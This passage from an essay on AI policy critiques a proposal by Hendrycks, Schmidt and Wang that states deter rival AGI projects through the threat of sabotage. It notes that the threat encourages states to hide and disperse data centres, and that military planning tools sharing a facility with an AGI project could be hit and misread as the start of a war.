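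The threat of sabotage could also encourage the behaviour it is supposed to prevent. A country that expected sabotage would have good reason to bury its data centres, spread the work over many sites and hide its progress, and its rivals would then know even less about what it was doing. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to make the arrangement safer by building large data centres away from cities and communicating clearly about what would provoke an attack. These precautions are sensible, but they require the kind of cooperation the scheme was meant to do without.

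The most immediate problem for a military pursuing both narrow AI and AGI is that its own tools might run in a data centre that a rival attacks. If the Pentagon's planning assistant shared a data centre with a company's AGI project, China might attack the building to stop that project. American commanders would then lose part of their planning system in the middle of a crisis, and could easily take the attack for the start of a war.
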